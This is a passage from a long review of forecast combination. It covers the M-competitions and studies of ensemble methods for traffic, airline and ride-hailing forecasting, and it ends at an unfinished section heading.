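Newbold and Granger also compared the five weighting schemes on 80 real monthly series. The schemes that ignored correlations were more accurate, and they favoured the one that weighted each method based on its squared errors over the last twelve months. These results agree with Smith and Wallis's simulations.

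Statisticians received the paper badly. Several discussants argued that if combining a Box–Jenkins forecast with another forecast improves it, the analyst must have chosen the wrong equation. Clemen (1989), in *Combining Forecasts: A Review and Annotated Bibliography*, traces the disagreement to the habits of statisticians at the time, who tried to identify the process behind the data and expected a good forecast to follow.

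Forecasters combine forecasts to test whether a model leaves out useful information. In the 1970s, Nelson and Cooper combined forecasts from large economic models with Box–Jenkins forecasts, and the errors fell significantly, so the economic models had missed something in the past figures. Clements calls a forecast conditionally efficient with respect to another if the best weight on the other is zero. A planner can apply the same test to an expensive travel model. If a simple trend gets a clearly nonzero weight when the two are combined, the model is leaving out information contained in the old traffic counts.

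#### Clemen's review

In 1989 Clemen listed more than 200 publications on combining forecasts and described their results as "virtually unanimous". Combining made forecasts more accurate, and simple averages often worked about as well as complicated weights. But he intended the review as a catalogue, not a critical assessment, so it can't show whether researchers had less reason to publish when averaging failed, as Qian and colleagues suspect.

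The publications on human judgement seem to disagree about how many forecasters are enough. Hogarth recommended between 6 and 20, while Libby and Blashfield found that most of the improvement came from the first two or three. Käso's formula for the variance of an average reconciles them. When all forecasts are unbiased and have the same variance and correlations, averaging *N* of them achieves 1 − 1/*N* of the reduction in variance that an unlimited number would bring. That share is half with two forecasts, two-thirds with three, 83% with six and 95% with twenty. The correlation affects the size of the total reduction but not these shares.

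#### The first three M-competitions

Spyros Makridakis organised the first M-competition, whose results appeared in 1982. It covered 1,001 series, most of them economic. Experts in each method forecast values that the organisers had held back, up to 18 months ahead for monthly series, eight quarters for quarterly series and six years for yearly series. They applied the most laborious methods, including Box–Jenkins, to a sample of 111 series.

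The organisers entered two combinations, a simple average and a weighted average that used the covariances of the methods' errors. Both did well, but the simple average did better and, as Wang and colleagues report, outperformed the individual methods overall. Clemen cites a comment by Robert Winkler, who thought it more important that the combinations did well on most types of series. An individual method may be excellent for monthly sales but poor for yearly population figures.

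Makridakis and Winkler then varied the number of methods in the simple average. As they added methods, accuracy improved and depended less on which methods they included. This is useful to a planner who has to use whatever models her consultants supply.

Winkler and Makridakis (1983) tried five procedures for estimating weights on the same 1,001 series, and two of them were more accurate overall than both the individual methods and the simple average. The weighted average that had lost to the simple average in the competition, by contrast, used covariances, which Winkler and Makridakis, like Newbold and Granger before them, found it was usually better to ignore. So the evidence from these series is against estimating correlations, but not against giving a method more weight when its recent errors have been small.

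Simmons used the sample of 111 series to test whether a combination of automatic methods could replace the Box–Jenkins expert. For forecasts one period ahead, an automatic version of Box–Jenkins combined with Holt–Winters had a median percentage error 2.6% lower than the experts' forecasts. The gain is small, and Simmons had tried several combinations, so part of it is probably luck. On 21 artificial series generated by equations of the Box–Jenkins type, the automatic version alone compared very well with the experts, and she recommends using it alone when the data are known to come from such a process. Wallis gives the theoretical reason that combining can't improve a forecast that is already the best possible, but nobody can be sure of having such a forecast for a real series.

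Makridakis organised two further competitions, M2 in 1993 and M3 in 2000, the latter with 3,003 series. Lemke and Gabrys report in *Forecasting and Forecast Combination in Airline Revenue Management Applications* that, across all three competitions, complex methods did not necessarily outperform simple ones, the ranking of methods changed with the error measure and the horizon, and combinations were on average more accurate than the individual methods.

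Critics objected to the choice of series in the M3 competition. Sandy Balkin suspected that the data, mostly financial and economic, had too little complex structure for sophisticated methods to exploit. Keith Ord added that a Box–Jenkins model needs at least 50 observations, more than many of the series had. Both objections bear more on whether complex methods beat simple ones than on whether to combine forecasts. Short series make it harder to identify one good model, which if anything is a reason to combine. Annual traffic counts on a road are usually short too, so they resemble the M3 series in that respect. Sensor readings are long and have strong daily and weekly patterns, which gives sophisticated methods the kind of structure Balkin thought M3 lacked.

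#### M4 and after

The M4 competition in 2018 used 100,000 time series. An equally weighted combination came third on the yearly series, and the median of four simple models came sixth overall, according to Wang and colleagues. Taking the median limits the effect of one absurd forecast. If four models predict 19,000, 20,000, 21,000 and 60,000 vehicles, the mean is 30,000 and the median is 20,500. Findings differ on whether the mean or the median is more accurate on ordinary data.

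The organisers counted 12 combinations among the 17 most accurate entries. The winner, a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network, was nearly 10% more accurate than their own benchmark, a simple average of three exponential smoothing methods. The runner-up was a combination weighted by a machine learning algorithm. The algorithm had learned from many series which methods suit which kinds of data, so it could set sensible weights for a series with a short record.

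A city with five completed road forecasts has too little data to estimate weights for combining forecasts. A database of several thousand forecasts from many cities might be enough, if the cities' models and methods were sufficiently similar.

Entrants in the M5 competition in 2020 forecast 42,840 series of Walmart sales. The winning entry was an equally weighted average of models that all used gradient boosting and differed mainly in their training data. It resembles bagging as much as it does the combination of rival methods that Bates and Granger had in mind.

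Developers have since extended learning across series by pretraining large models on many thousands of series. Forecasters can apply these models to a new series without fitting them, which makes it easy to run several and combine their forecasts. Garza and Rosillo (2025) did so in *TimeCopilot*, software that supports such combinations, and reported state-of-the-art probability forecasts on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with about 144,000 series. A high rank on a benchmark shows that a combination is more accurate than the entries ranked below it, but measuring how much the combining contributed also requires each component's score on the same series.

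Pretrained models pose two difficulties for this kind of test. Their developers train them on many of the same public datasets, so their errors may be strongly correlated, in which case averaging their forecasts improves accuracy little. Those datasets can also include old competition data. A model trained on the M4 series, including the outcomes, may score well on M4 because it has memorised them, and so may any combination that includes that model. GIFT-Eval addresses this problem by supplying training data that exclude the test series, but developers can still train on other data.

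### Airline bookings and tourist arrivals

Passengers who pay high fares tend to book late, so airlines forecast how many will come and hold seats for them. Airlines also forecast cancellations to estimate roughly how many more tickets than seats they can sell. Lemke and Gabrys worked on both problems with Lufthansa Systems, whose existing method compared a flight's current figures with those of similar past flights. An earlier project had significantly improved the demand forecasts by combining forecasts, and Lemke and Gabrys set out to test whether combining would also improve the cancellation forecasts.

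In *Combinations of Time Series Forecasts*, Lemke (2010) shows how a more accurate cancellation forecast can make an airline's forecast of net bookings (bookings minus cancellations) worse. Suppose that 190 people book and 20 cancel, which leaves 170. If the airline forecasts 200 bookings and 30 cancellations, both forecasts are 10 too high, but the errors cancel out and the net forecast of 170 is correct. If combining forecasts then corrects the cancellation forecast to 20, the net forecast rises to 180, which is 10 too high.

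The same can happen in a four-step travel model, where the forecast of bus passengers depends on the total number of trips and the share made by bus. If the model overestimates trips and underestimates the bus share, a combination that improves only the bus share can worsen the passenger forecast. Planners who test combinations should therefore measure the accuracy of the forecast they will use, as Lemke did with net bookings, and not only the accuracy of the step where they combined forecasts.

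In tourism, Wong, Song, Witt and Wu (2007) tested combined forecasts of visitor numbers to Hong Kong from ten countries and regions, using four types of model and three ways of combining them. Whether combining helped depended on where the visitors came from and on the method. The combined forecasts were almost never less accurate than the worst single model, and Wong and colleagues conclude that combining considerably reduces the risk of a forecasting failure. That is true, but for weights between zero and one it also follows from arithmetic, because such a combination can't have a larger mean squared error than its worst component. Whether a combination beats the best single model depends on the data, and in this study it did not always do so.

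Planners with few past outcomes could use a cruder way of setting weights, which Lemke and Gabrys say works well for small samples. Each model's weight is the share of past occasions on which its forecast was the closest. A model that came closest for seven of the last ten roads would get 0.7, however large its errors were on the other three. One very large error therefore can't dominate the weights, but the method also ignores the difference between small and large errors.

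### Forecasts without interventions

The competitions could include so many series because they need little information about each one. The organisers hide the last part of a series, collect the forecasts and compare them with what happened. They don't need to know what caused the changes, and most of the methods use only the past values of the series. In a survey by Armstrong that Simmons cites, 95% of 21 experts expected models with explanatory variables to be more accurate than methods that only extrapolate past values, but the published comparisons did not show that they generally were.

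Forecasting competitions don't show that a planner should use extrapolation to estimate the effect of a toll, or even include it in a combination. Suppose a travel model predicts 24,000 vehicles a day without the toll and 19,000 with it, while a trend fitted to past counts predicts 22,000 in both cases because it doesn't account for the toll. Averaging the two forecasts gives 23,000 without the toll and 20,500 with it, so the predicted effect shrinks from 5,000 vehicles to 2,500. The average may well be closer to next year's count, especially if the travel model tends to be too high or too low. But the effect is halved only because the trend can't respond to the toll, and a competition that compares forecasts with actual counts wouldn't reveal that mistake.

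## What reviews of transport research report

In their 2021 review in *Transportation Research Part C*, Wu and Levinson cover methods and applications inside and outside transport. They object that choosing a single model also means choosing one type of equation, one way of finding patterns and often one source of data, and that these choices are partly arbitrary. A combination can instead draw on all the available information.

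Wu and Levinson found that combining generally made forecasts more accurate and more robust in many fields, particularly weather forecasting. But researchers in different disciplines had developed their methods largely in isolation, and transport modellers knew little about them and rarely used them. To bring the methods together, Wu and Levinson sorted them into two groups, combining models and combining data, which can overlap.

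### Combining models and combining data

The bypass forecasts from three different models are an example of combining models. To illustrate combining data, suppose a planner wants to know how many people travel from a suburb to the city centre each day. She fits a model to a household survey and gets 4,000, then fits the same model to mobile phone records and gets 5,200. The average is 4,600. The two errors have partly different causes, because survey respondents forget some trips and a phone company has records only of its own customers. She could also merge the data sets and fit the model once, but then she would not see that the two estimates differ by 1,200 people.

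A forecaster can combine models and data sets at the same time. Suppose each forecast's error has two unrelated parts, one from the model with a variance of 60 and one from the data with a variance of 40, for a total of 100. Averaging three models fitted to the same data cuts the model's part to 20 at best and leaves the data's part at 40, for a total of 60. Averaging one model's forecasts from two data sets gives 60 + 20 = 80. Fitting all three models to both data sets and averaging the six forecasts gives 20 + 20 = 40. The variance would fall to about 17 if the six errors were entirely unrelated, but the forecasts share three models and two data sets.

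### Ensembles of ensembles

An ensemble of ensembles combines the outputs of other ensembles. A forecaster who picks one way of combining models still relies on a single method, and Wu and Levinson want to reduce that dependence too. In their ride-hailing study, they averaged the forecasts of three meta-learners, each of which combined the same five models.

Meteorologists also combine forecasts. *The importance of ensemble techniques for operational space weather forecasting* (2018) describes the "grand ensembles" used in weather and climate prediction, which contain at least two nested ensembles. A forecaster could build one from several weather centres' forecasts, each based on many runs of the centre's own model. According to the paper, operational forecasters tend to weight the components equally, while researchers use complicated weights more often.

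The extra layer can help even though it adds no new information. The two models from the earlier table, whose errors have standard deviations of 10 and 12 and a correlation of 0.5, show why. Their best weights are 0.68 and 0.32. Averaging that combination with the simple average is the same as using weights of 0.59 and 0.41, halfway between the best weights and equal ones. With about 22 past outcomes, the simple average and the estimated weights both had a variance of 91, about 4 above the lowest possible 87. The excess variance comes from unequal weights being better in the first case and from estimation error in the second. It grows with the square of the error in the weights, so averaging the two combinations cuts each excess to a quarter, or about 1. The result has a variance of about 89, lower than either combination alone.

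Wu and Levinson also applied their methods to transport cases and found that combining could make forecasts more accurate and reliable. Wu's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Theory of Ensemble Forecasting*, reports the results by method. Simple and weighted averages had mixed results. Meta-learners improved significantly on the individual models but needed enough data to calibrate. However, a linear meta-learner, which gives each model a fixed weight, did well even with little data. The ensemble of ensembles was generally the most accurate.

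The simple average does worse in this ranking than it did in the forecasting competitions, possibly because of the amount of data. Under Elliott and Liao's rule, estimating weights for five models from 4,000 observations adds only about 0.1% to the mean squared error. A modeller who predicts trips between thousands of pairs of zones can have that many observations.

### Which forecasts still rely on one model

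Some transport researchers had studied combinations before 2021. Vlahogianni, Karlaftis and Golias reviewed the large literature on short-term traffic forecasting in the same journal in 2014. *Improving short-term traffic forecasts* (Tselentis, Vlahogianni and Karlaftis, 2015) compared combining models with choosing one. It used time series models of travel speed based on traffic volume, weather and how speeds change over time and along the road. Combining models of different complexity was most likely to give the best accuracy, and it was less risky than choosing a single, more complex model. In this application, weights from a linear regression seemed to work better than Bayesian ones.

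By 2025 ensembles were a standard option for forecasting traffic congestion. In *Advances in Traffic Congestion Prediction*, Mystakidis, Koukaras and Tjortjis (2025) review more than a hundred articles and treat ensembles as one of four types of model, alongside statistical models, machine learning and deep learning (neural networks with many layers). They consider ensembles better suited than statistical models to complex and changing traffic, but warn that ensembles, like the other newer methods, can need a lot of computing power and can overfit, which means learning accidental features of the data that won't recur.

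Ensembles are still far from dominant, though. *Congestion Forecasting Using Machine Learning Techniques* (2025) classifies 115 studies from 2010 to 2024 by their technique. Deep neural networks account for 54 of them, and graph convolutional networks, which account for how roads connect, make up another 12. Ensembles are grouped with fuzzy systems, hybrids and other methods in a remainder of 31 studies, so they are the main technique in at most 27% of the total. The reviewers excluded studies that used only traditional statistical methods, so the count misses combinations of time series models like that of Tselentis and colleagues.

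Ali, Sharafian and colleagues (2026) also focus on neural networks in *Advanced computational models for urban traffic flow prediction*, which reviews the field by type of network. For future work, they highlight training on data that stay with separate owners, making models easier to explain, and running them on limited computing resources. Combining forecasts is not among the directions they highlight.

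*Complex seasonality in bus urban mobility* (de Zea-Graells, Grifoll and colleagues, 2025) used limited training data to forecast bus passenger numbers one week ahead. Simple conventional models did better than sophisticated ones, and ensembles did better than both.

Studies of individual travel choices have also started to combine models. Examples include Hess and van Cranenburgh's work on model averaging and *An Ensemble Approach to Route Choice* (2025), a University of Sydney thesis. The thesis reports that ensembles of different kinds of model predicted routes better than the individual models when they used soft voting, which averages the probabilities that the models give to each route. If one model gives the motorway a probability of 0.8 and two others give it 0.4, a majority vote would choose the other road, but soft voting would choose the motorway, with an average probability of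 0.53. The thesis comes from the same engineering school as Wu's, so it is only weak evidence that the idea has spread.

The recent traffic reviews have little bearing on forecasts for new roads or the growth of whole districts. Mystakidis and colleagues define long-term prediction as several hours to weeks ahead, whereas a planner may need to forecast twenty years ahead. Ensembles are now familiar in forecasts of traffic over the next few minutes or hours, so Wu and Levinson's description is out of date there, but these reviews give no reason to revise it for long-range forecasts of travel and land use.

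### How much the favourable findings prove

If researchers publish mainly when combining helps, as Qian and colleagues suspect, the published gains will be too large. Suppose many teams test a method that has no effect on average, and their measured gains vary by chance around zero with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If only the teams with positive results publish, the average published gain will be about 4 percentage points.

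*Congestion Forecasting Using Machine Learning Techniques* acknowledges this bias, and its authors tried to limit reporting biases by searching several databases, following citations and consulting experts. These steps can find published studies that a narrower search would miss, but they are unlikely to find many unpublished tests. The authors also excluded papers more than two years old with fewer than five citations, which could strengthen the bias if researchers cite disappointing results less often.

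Studies also differ in the baselines they compare ensembles with. *Explainable Stacking-Based Learning Model for Traffic Forecasting* (2024) reports that a stacking model was more accurate than baselines that included LightGBM and XGBoost, two popular gradient boosting programs. But *A Survey of Ensemble Learning* counts both programs as ensembles, so the stacking model's advantage over them isn't evidence that combining models works better than using a single one.

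The baseline matters even more when the reported gain is very large. *Ensemble Learning-based Algorithms for Traffic Flow Prediction in Smart Traffic Systems* reports a performance improvement of 93.52% for a method that includes bagging. A simple average of equally accurate, unbiased forecasts could cut the mean squared error by that much only if the correlation between their errors were below 0.07, however many forecasts it included. Errors from models fitted to the same traffic data are rarely so weakly correlated, so the reported improvement is probably due more to a weak baseline or a different measure of performance than to averaging.

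*An Experimental Study on Decomposition-Based Deep Ensemble Learning for Traffic Flow Forecasting* (2024) covers ensemble methods that split a traffic series into simpler parts, such as a slow trend and a daily cycle, forecast each part separately, and then put the parts back together. None of the parts is a complete traffic forecast, so success with these methods is not evidence for averaging rival forecasts.

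Results from other fields are also more mixed than Wu and Levinson's general conclusion might suggest. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), a paper on epidemic forecasting, reports that the combined COVID-19 forecast of the CDC, the US public health agency, beat the best single model by only 1%. The agency's combined flu forecasts have often ranked below individual models. The best single model is hard to beat, so a combination that roughly matches it is still a good choice.

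The paper attributes the small gains to highly correlated errors among the epidemic models. The errors were correlated because most forecasters used a small set of methods and the same surveillance data, and tried to make each model as accurate as possible on its own. This explanation would also apply to travel models that share one city's data.

### The case for adoption and its costs

Wu and Levinson want transport modellers to recognise ensembles as a formal method. In *Ensemble Models of For-Hire Vehicle Trips* they accept that single models are still useful for analysis, but they think the single-model approach has "outlived its historical role in forecasting". Data often support several models almost equally well, and which one looks best can depend on how the modeller measures error. A model with a small average error may still make a few very large errors, which a modeller who looks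 at only one measure could miss.

They conclude that ensembles are generally better or "no worse" than the best single model. But in their own results for the number of trips starting or ending in each New York zone, several combinations, including the ensemble of ensembles, were less accurate than the best single model.

Wu and Levinson concede that ensembles take more work to calibrate and interpret. Their ensemble of ensembles used five base models and three meta-learners, with the training data divided in three different ways, so it required 24 fitted models before the final averaging. They also acknowledge that the results are harder to explain to the public, and even to people with some technical understanding of modelling. They suspect that these difficulties have slowed adoption.

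Some methods of combining forecasts give results that are harder to explain than others. A planner who averages three forecasts can say so at a public meeting and show all three. If she combines them with a random forest, she may struggle to explain why the result is close to the highest forecast for one road and close to the lowest for the next.

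## Tests on traffic flows and trip counts

Short-term traffic is a good place to test the more complicated ways of combining forecasts. A traffic control centre's sensors show within the hour how accurate its forecast of the next hour was, and the centre doesn't have to explain that forecast at a public meeting.

### An hour ahead in Arcadia

*Consensus Ensemble System for Traffic Flow Prediction* (Zhan, Gomes and colleagues, 2018) combined five models of the traffic at 14 sensors on main roads in Arcadia, California, using 2015 data. Every fifteen minutes, each sensor gives a reading in cars per hour. Once an hour, the system uses the latest four readings to forecast the next four.

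The models come from different families. ARMAX is related to the Box–Jenkins method but also uses the historical average for the time of day. Partial least squares finds patterns in the last twelve hours of traffic that tend to precede particular patterns in the next hour. Support vector regression fits a curve and ignores errors smaller than a set margin. Kernel ridge regression and Gaussian process regression, which are closely related, give more weight to past periods that resemble the last twelve hours.

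Zhan and colleagues trained the models on 120 days of readings and refitted them every hour. They counted how often each model had the smallest error at each time of day. No model dominated, and none consistently had the smallest error over a continuous part of the day.

The system combines the five forecasts in three steps.

1. It removes an extreme forecast. In the main version, the highest forecast goes if it is more than five times the median. Otherwise the lowest goes if it is less than a fifth of the median. If the models forecast 620, 640, 650, 700 and 4,000 cars an hour, the median is 650 and the system drops the 4,000.
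2. It takes a weighted average. The weights can't be negative, they sum to one, and the system re-estimates them every hour from the models' recent errors.
3. It adds a correction based on its own recent errors. If the combined forecasts have lately been 40 cars too low on average, and the system corrects half of that, it raises the next forecast by 20.

The last step can correct a bias that all five models share, which weights that sum to one leave in place.

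The system estimates the weights by comparing the models' last 80 forecasts with the readings that followed. At one reading every fifteen minutes, that is 20 hours, although the paper gives it as 80 hours. Ordinary stacking shuffles the data before dividing it, so a model could train on Thursday's traffic to predict Wednesday's. Zhan and colleagues kept the readings in order, so every forecast came from a model fitted only to earlier data. They also gave recent errors more influence. At one of the rates they tried, an error from an hour ago counts 82% as much as the latest one, and one from five hours ago counts 37% as much. They also penalised weights that would make the combined forecast vary a lot, which favours models whose forecasts don't all move together.

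They chose settings such as the rate of decay by trying 50 random sets of values on one part of the data, then tested the system on later readings. The paper doesn't state how many days the test covered. The table compares three combinations with the best single model at each sensor, all with extreme forecasts removed. The mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign.

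| Combination | Average reduction in mean absolute error | Largest reduction at any sensor | Average reduction in the scatter of absolute errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 2.1% | 5.1% | 3.0% |
| Ordinary stacked weights | 3.9% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| Full system | 4.7% | 16.3% | 6.6% |

Zhan and colleagues used the test results to pick the best single model at each sensor, which was kernel ridge regression at eight sensors, support vector regression at five and Gaussian process regression at one. A control centre that used one model everywhere would therefore have had larger errors than the single-model errors used in this comparison. The full system cut the error from 42.0 to 35.2 cars an hour at one sensor, but only matched the best model at two others.

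Much of the simple average's success depended on removing extreme forecasts. When they were included, the average was less accurate than the best single model at 8 of the 14 sensors. Removing them reduced that number to two, with a tie at one other sensor. It also lowered the average's mean absolute error by 5.8% and the scatter of its absolute errors by 42%, so the step mainly prevented rare but very large errors.

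Zhan and colleagues also tested ridge regression and the lasso, which other researchers had proposed for combining traffic models. Both allow negative weights and weights that do not sum to one. The lasso was less accurate than the best single model at all 14 sensors, and ridge regression was less accurate than the simple average at ten. Estimating the weights was therefore worthwhile in Arcadia only when the method also restricted them.

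### Turn delays in Beijing

*A Stacking-based Model for Urban Traffic Time-series Prediction* (Liu and Lu, 2015) forecasts how long vehicles take to get through 400 main intersections in Beijing. Liu and Lu used delays calculated from taxi GPS records from March to June 2011, in fifteen-minute periods, with separate figures for left turns, right turns and going straight on. Each model predicted a delay from three earlier records, apparently those for the same turn at the same time on the same day of the week.

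They stacked six models: the historical mean, a linear regression, a time series model, two kinds of neural network and a support vector machine. Their meta-learner starts with the model that has the smallest mean absolute error. It then adds the model that most improves the combination, and repeats this until it has dealt with all six. At each step, the existing combination gets the weight

*p* = 1/2 + (*E*₂ − *E*₁) / (2*D*),

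where *E*₁ is the error of the existing combination, *E*₂ is the error of the new model, and *D* is the average squared difference between their forecasts. Liu and Lu rescale the errors first. But if *E*₁ and *E*₂ are ordinary mean squared errors and the forecasts are unbiased, this is Bates and Granger's formula in another form. Take the two models from the earlier table, with error variances of 100 and 144 and a correlation of 0.5. The average squared difference between their forecasts is 100 + 144 − 120 = 124, so *p* is 0.5 + 44/248, or 0.68, the same weight as before. Adding one model at a time means estimating one weight at a time, so the method never needs all fifteen correlations between six models at once.

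Liu and Lu compared stacking with four other ways of combining the same models:

- equal weights
- "optimal" weights, calculated from all the variances and correlations of the errors
- weights that minimise the absolute errors on past data
- weights that minimise the variance, without negative values.

Stacking had the lowest squared errors of the five combinations at most times of day, and in the great majority of cases its squared errors were no higher than those of the best single model. The weights that minimised past absolute errors did worst, often by a wide margin. The optimal weights practically tied with stacking on absolute errors. Liu and Lu present the results as charts, without percentage gains.

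The test was easier than the one in Arcadia. Liu and Lu split the records at random, using 70% for training and 30% for testing, and averaged the results over ten splits. A model could therefore train on delays from June and be tested on delays from May. They also chose the settings for the support vector machine and one of the neural networks at random, and that network was the least accurate model. Better settings might have produced a stronger single model to compare with stacking.

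Liu and Lu also offer a mathematical proof that stacking works. It uses the same subtraction as the section on why combining reduces error, but with unequal weights, so it doesn't guarantee that stacking is as accurate as the best component.

### Neural and pretrained models

The models that researchers combined in 2025 and 2026 are often much more accurate than those used in Arcadia and Beijing, but some are much worse than others in the same combination.

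*Less is More* (Guettala, Zhao and Gulyás, 2025) tested every combination of four neural components on two widely used sets of speed data. METR-LA covers 207 highway sensors in Los Angeles over four months, and PEMS-BAY covers 325 sensors in the San Francisco Bay Area over six. One component treats each sensor separately, and the other three represent in different ways how traffic at one sensor affects the others. The components are trained together inside one network, not fitted as separate models, and a gate controls how much each contributes.

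In forecasts of traffic speeds an hour ahead in Los Angeles, the best single component had a mean absolute error of 3.11, and all four together had 3.10. The best pair had 2.99, about 4% less than the best single component. In the Bay Area, the two best single components each had an error of 1.63. No pair did better, and all four together had an error of 1.65. The best pair in Los Angeles was the best of 15 configurations compared on the same test data, so part of its lead may be luck.

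One pair in the Bay Area had an error of 1.93, although its components had errors of 1.63 and 1.88 on their own. This can happen because training the components together changes them, whereas an average of finished forecasts can't have a larger error than its worst component.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REATS*, used a language model to set the weights. The language model receives a summary of a series' recent behaviour, such as its trend, regular cycles and noise, along with the weights that worked best on three similar past series and a description of each forecasting model. It then writes out its reasoning and assigns each forecasting model a percentage weight. Zhang and colleagues trained it first on weights that were best in hindsight, then by rewarding weights that produced small forecasting errors.

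REATS was tested on eight data sets, including a standard traffic benchmark, with one group of four pretrained models and another of four smaller neural models. It had the lowest average error in both groups. The table shows the mean squared errors for the traffic benchmark only.

| Method | Four pretrained models | Four smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.083 | 0.067 |
| Worst single model | 0.988 | 2.174 |
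| Simple average | 0.151 | 0.835 |
| Weights inversely proportional to squared errors in training data | 0.083 | 0.075 |
| Best fixed weights in training data | 0.082 | 0.086 |
| REATS | 0.076 | 0.082 |

With the pretrained models, REATS had an error 8.5% lower than that of the best single model, while the best fixed weights improved on that model by only about 1%. With the smaller models, REATS was 23% worse than the best one, because the other three had errors more than thirty times as large and were hardly worth including.

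The simple average did badly compared with the best model in both groups. Its error was about half that of a typical component, but 81% higher than that of the best pretrained model and more than twelve times that of the best smaller model. Even crudely weighting the models by their past squared errors cut the error with the smaller models from 0.835 to 0.075.

Zhang and colleagues gave general-purpose language models the same information without the special training. On traffic, these did worse than the best single model in both groups. REATS also performed poorly when combining models that were not used in its training. After training on the smaller models, it combined a group of pretrained models with an error of 0.141 on traffic, while the best of those models alone had an error of 0.083.

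*Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (Lee, Toner and colleagues, 2025) combines the forecasts of a pretrained model with those of a simple linear model that keeps learning from new data. Each forecast's weight falls exponentially with its accumulated error. One set of weights is based on all past errors and a second on only recent ones, and the system blends the two sets according to how well each has worked.

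On the traffic benchmark, adding the linear model made all four pretrained models more accurate at all three horizons tested. For forecasts 30 readings ahead, it cut the error of the weakest pretrained model by 15% and that of the strongest, Chronos, by 2%. The best combination was 2% to 4% more accurate than the best pretrained model alone, depending on the horizon. Part of that gain may come from the linear model's own accuracy, since it had the advantage of learning from local data. An unweighted average of the two forecasts performed poorly.

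Lee and colleagues left a fifth pretrained model, TimesFM, out of the traffic test because its developers had trained it on the same data. Zhang and colleagues included a model of that name in their own test, so some of their traffic results may overstate accuracy for the same reason.

Newer pretrained models have also raised the standard a combination has to beat. In *Time Series Foundation Models as Strong Baselines in Transportation Forecasting*, Yanes-Pulido and Rodrigues (2026) tested the pretrained model Chronos-2 on ten transport data sets without local training. For traffic volumes on Californian highways, its mean absolute error was 18.8 vehicles, against 19.2 for the best specialised neural network. It did less well on METR-LA, where its error an hour ahead was 4.72 miles per hour, against 3.60 for a specialised network and 4.02 for a simple method based on historical averages and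 linear regression. A gain should therefore be credited to combining only if the combination beats both a recent pretrained model and a simple local one.

### Incidents and unusual days

Control centres most need good forecasts when an incident disrupts traffic. Accidents can lengthen travel times by 37–43%, according to figures cited in *Towards Resilient Transportation* (2025), and also make forecasts much less accurate.

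Averaging can't correct for a crash that happens after the models have run, because every forecast is then too high. At the next hourly update, a system like the one in Arcadia would lower its forecasts in response to the error. This helps if the road is still blocked, but makes the forecasts too low if it has just reopened.

Removing extreme forecasts protects against a faulty model, but it can also discard the only useful forecast on an unusual day. If four models forecast the usual 800 cars an hour and a fifth responds to signs of a blockage by forecasting 100, the rule used in Arcadia drops the 100 because it is less than 20% of the median. Zhan and colleagues report errors only for the test period as a whole, so their results don't show how often this happened.

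Weights that adapt to recent errors respond only as fast as the system updates them. Lee and colleagues updated theirs every 200 readings. For a road sensor that reports every fifteen minutes, updates would be about two days apart, which is soon enough to adjust to a long closure but not to a crash.

A more direct approach is to train a component for abnormal traffic. *Arterial Network Traffic State Prediction with Connected Vehicle Data* (2026) compares three versions of a neural network for city roads. The first uses only current data, the second adds data on typical past traffic, and the third also adds a separate component for abnormal conditions. The data on typical traffic helped little in abnormal conditions and sometimes made the forecasts worse, because an incident breaks the daily pattern. The separate component improved forecasts substantially in both normal and abnormal conditions,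 although errors remained higher in abnormal ones. Like the components that Guettala and colleagues tested, it is a specialised part of a single model, so this result isn't evidence that averaging ordinary models would help after a crash.

Another option is to give the combination information that the first models lack. Zrigui, Khoulji and Kerkeb (2025), in *Using ensemble learning with hybrid graph neural networks and transformers*, used a random forest or gradient boosting, with inputs such as weather, holidays and road incidents, to correct a neural network's forecasts. They report smaller errors than those of several single neural networks on three standard data sets. Those comparisons don't show how much of the improvement came from combining and how much from the extra information.

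### Computing cost

In Arcadia, refitting the five models and making an hour's forecasts took 2.42 seconds on an ordinary dual-core processor, of which estimating the weights took only 0.02 seconds. At that speed, the processor could update more than a thousand sensors, one after another, within each hour. Lee and colleagues' system added 0.38 seconds per update on two processors.

Combining neural networks takes more computing time, because each additional network has to run. In tests by Guettala and colleagues, forecasting the Los Angeles test data took 1.10 seconds with the best single network, 2.83 with the best pair and 6.04 with all four. The pair was also more accurate than the full set.

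The language model in REATS took about 1.1 seconds to choose the weights for each series. Processing 1,000 sensors one after another would take about 18 minutes, which is too slow for forecasts 15 minutes ahead unless the control centre runs several copies of the model at once.

### Ride-hailing trips in Chicago and New York

Planners who forecast trips between districts usually have far fewer observations than a control centre does. In *Ensemble Models of For-Hire Vehicle Trips*, Wu and Levinson test ensemble models on trips by services such as Uber and Lyft, in some tasks with a few hundred observations and others with tens of thousands.

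The Chicago data were daily trips averaged over 26 Wednesdays in the first half of 2019, and the New York data were averaged over 30 Wednesdays from July 2017. The zones were 794 census tracts in Chicago and 239 larger taxi zones in New York. The first task was to predict how many trips start and end in each zone. The models used each zone's area, jobs, workers, median income and share of non-family households, and the number of jobs within 30 minutes by public transport. The second task was to predict the number of trips from each zone to every other zone, and the models also used the road distance between them.

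The five base models were a linear regression, a single decision tree, a random forest, a gradient boosting machine and a small neural network with six neurons. For the first task, Wu and Levinson randomly divided the zones into a training group and a test group 400 times, each time fitting everything on the first and measuring errors on the second. The repetitions show how much the results depend on which zones are in the test group, but they all reuse the same zones, so they don't show how the results would vary between cities. The test also measures accuracy for unfamiliar zones in the same period, not for future years.

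In Chicago, the simple average and a weighted average both beat the best single model on absolute and squared errors. They also had the fewest very bad results in the 400 repetitions. The linear meta-learner and the average of the three meta-learners had lower squared errors than the single models, but not significantly lower absolute errors. The two more flexible meta-learners, a random forest and a gradient boosting machine, brought no noticeable gain.

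In New York, where the data had less than a third as many zones, linear regression was the best single model, and only the simple average beat it. Linear stacking did about as well as linear regression, while the weighted average and the two flexible meta-learners did worse. The decision tree was especially inaccurate there. When Wu and Levinson removed it, the simple average of the other four models had smaller absolute and squared errors than linear regression, and its errors were no more variable.

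The results reversed for trips between zones. New York's 239 zones form 57,121 pairs, and Chicago's 794 form about 630,000. The simple average was about as accurate as the best single model, gradient boosting. Stacking had clearly smaller squared errors than gradient boosting. Its absolute errors were also slightly smaller, but not significantly so. Of the three meta-learners, the linear one was the best, and averaging all three was better still.

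#### Why the results reversed

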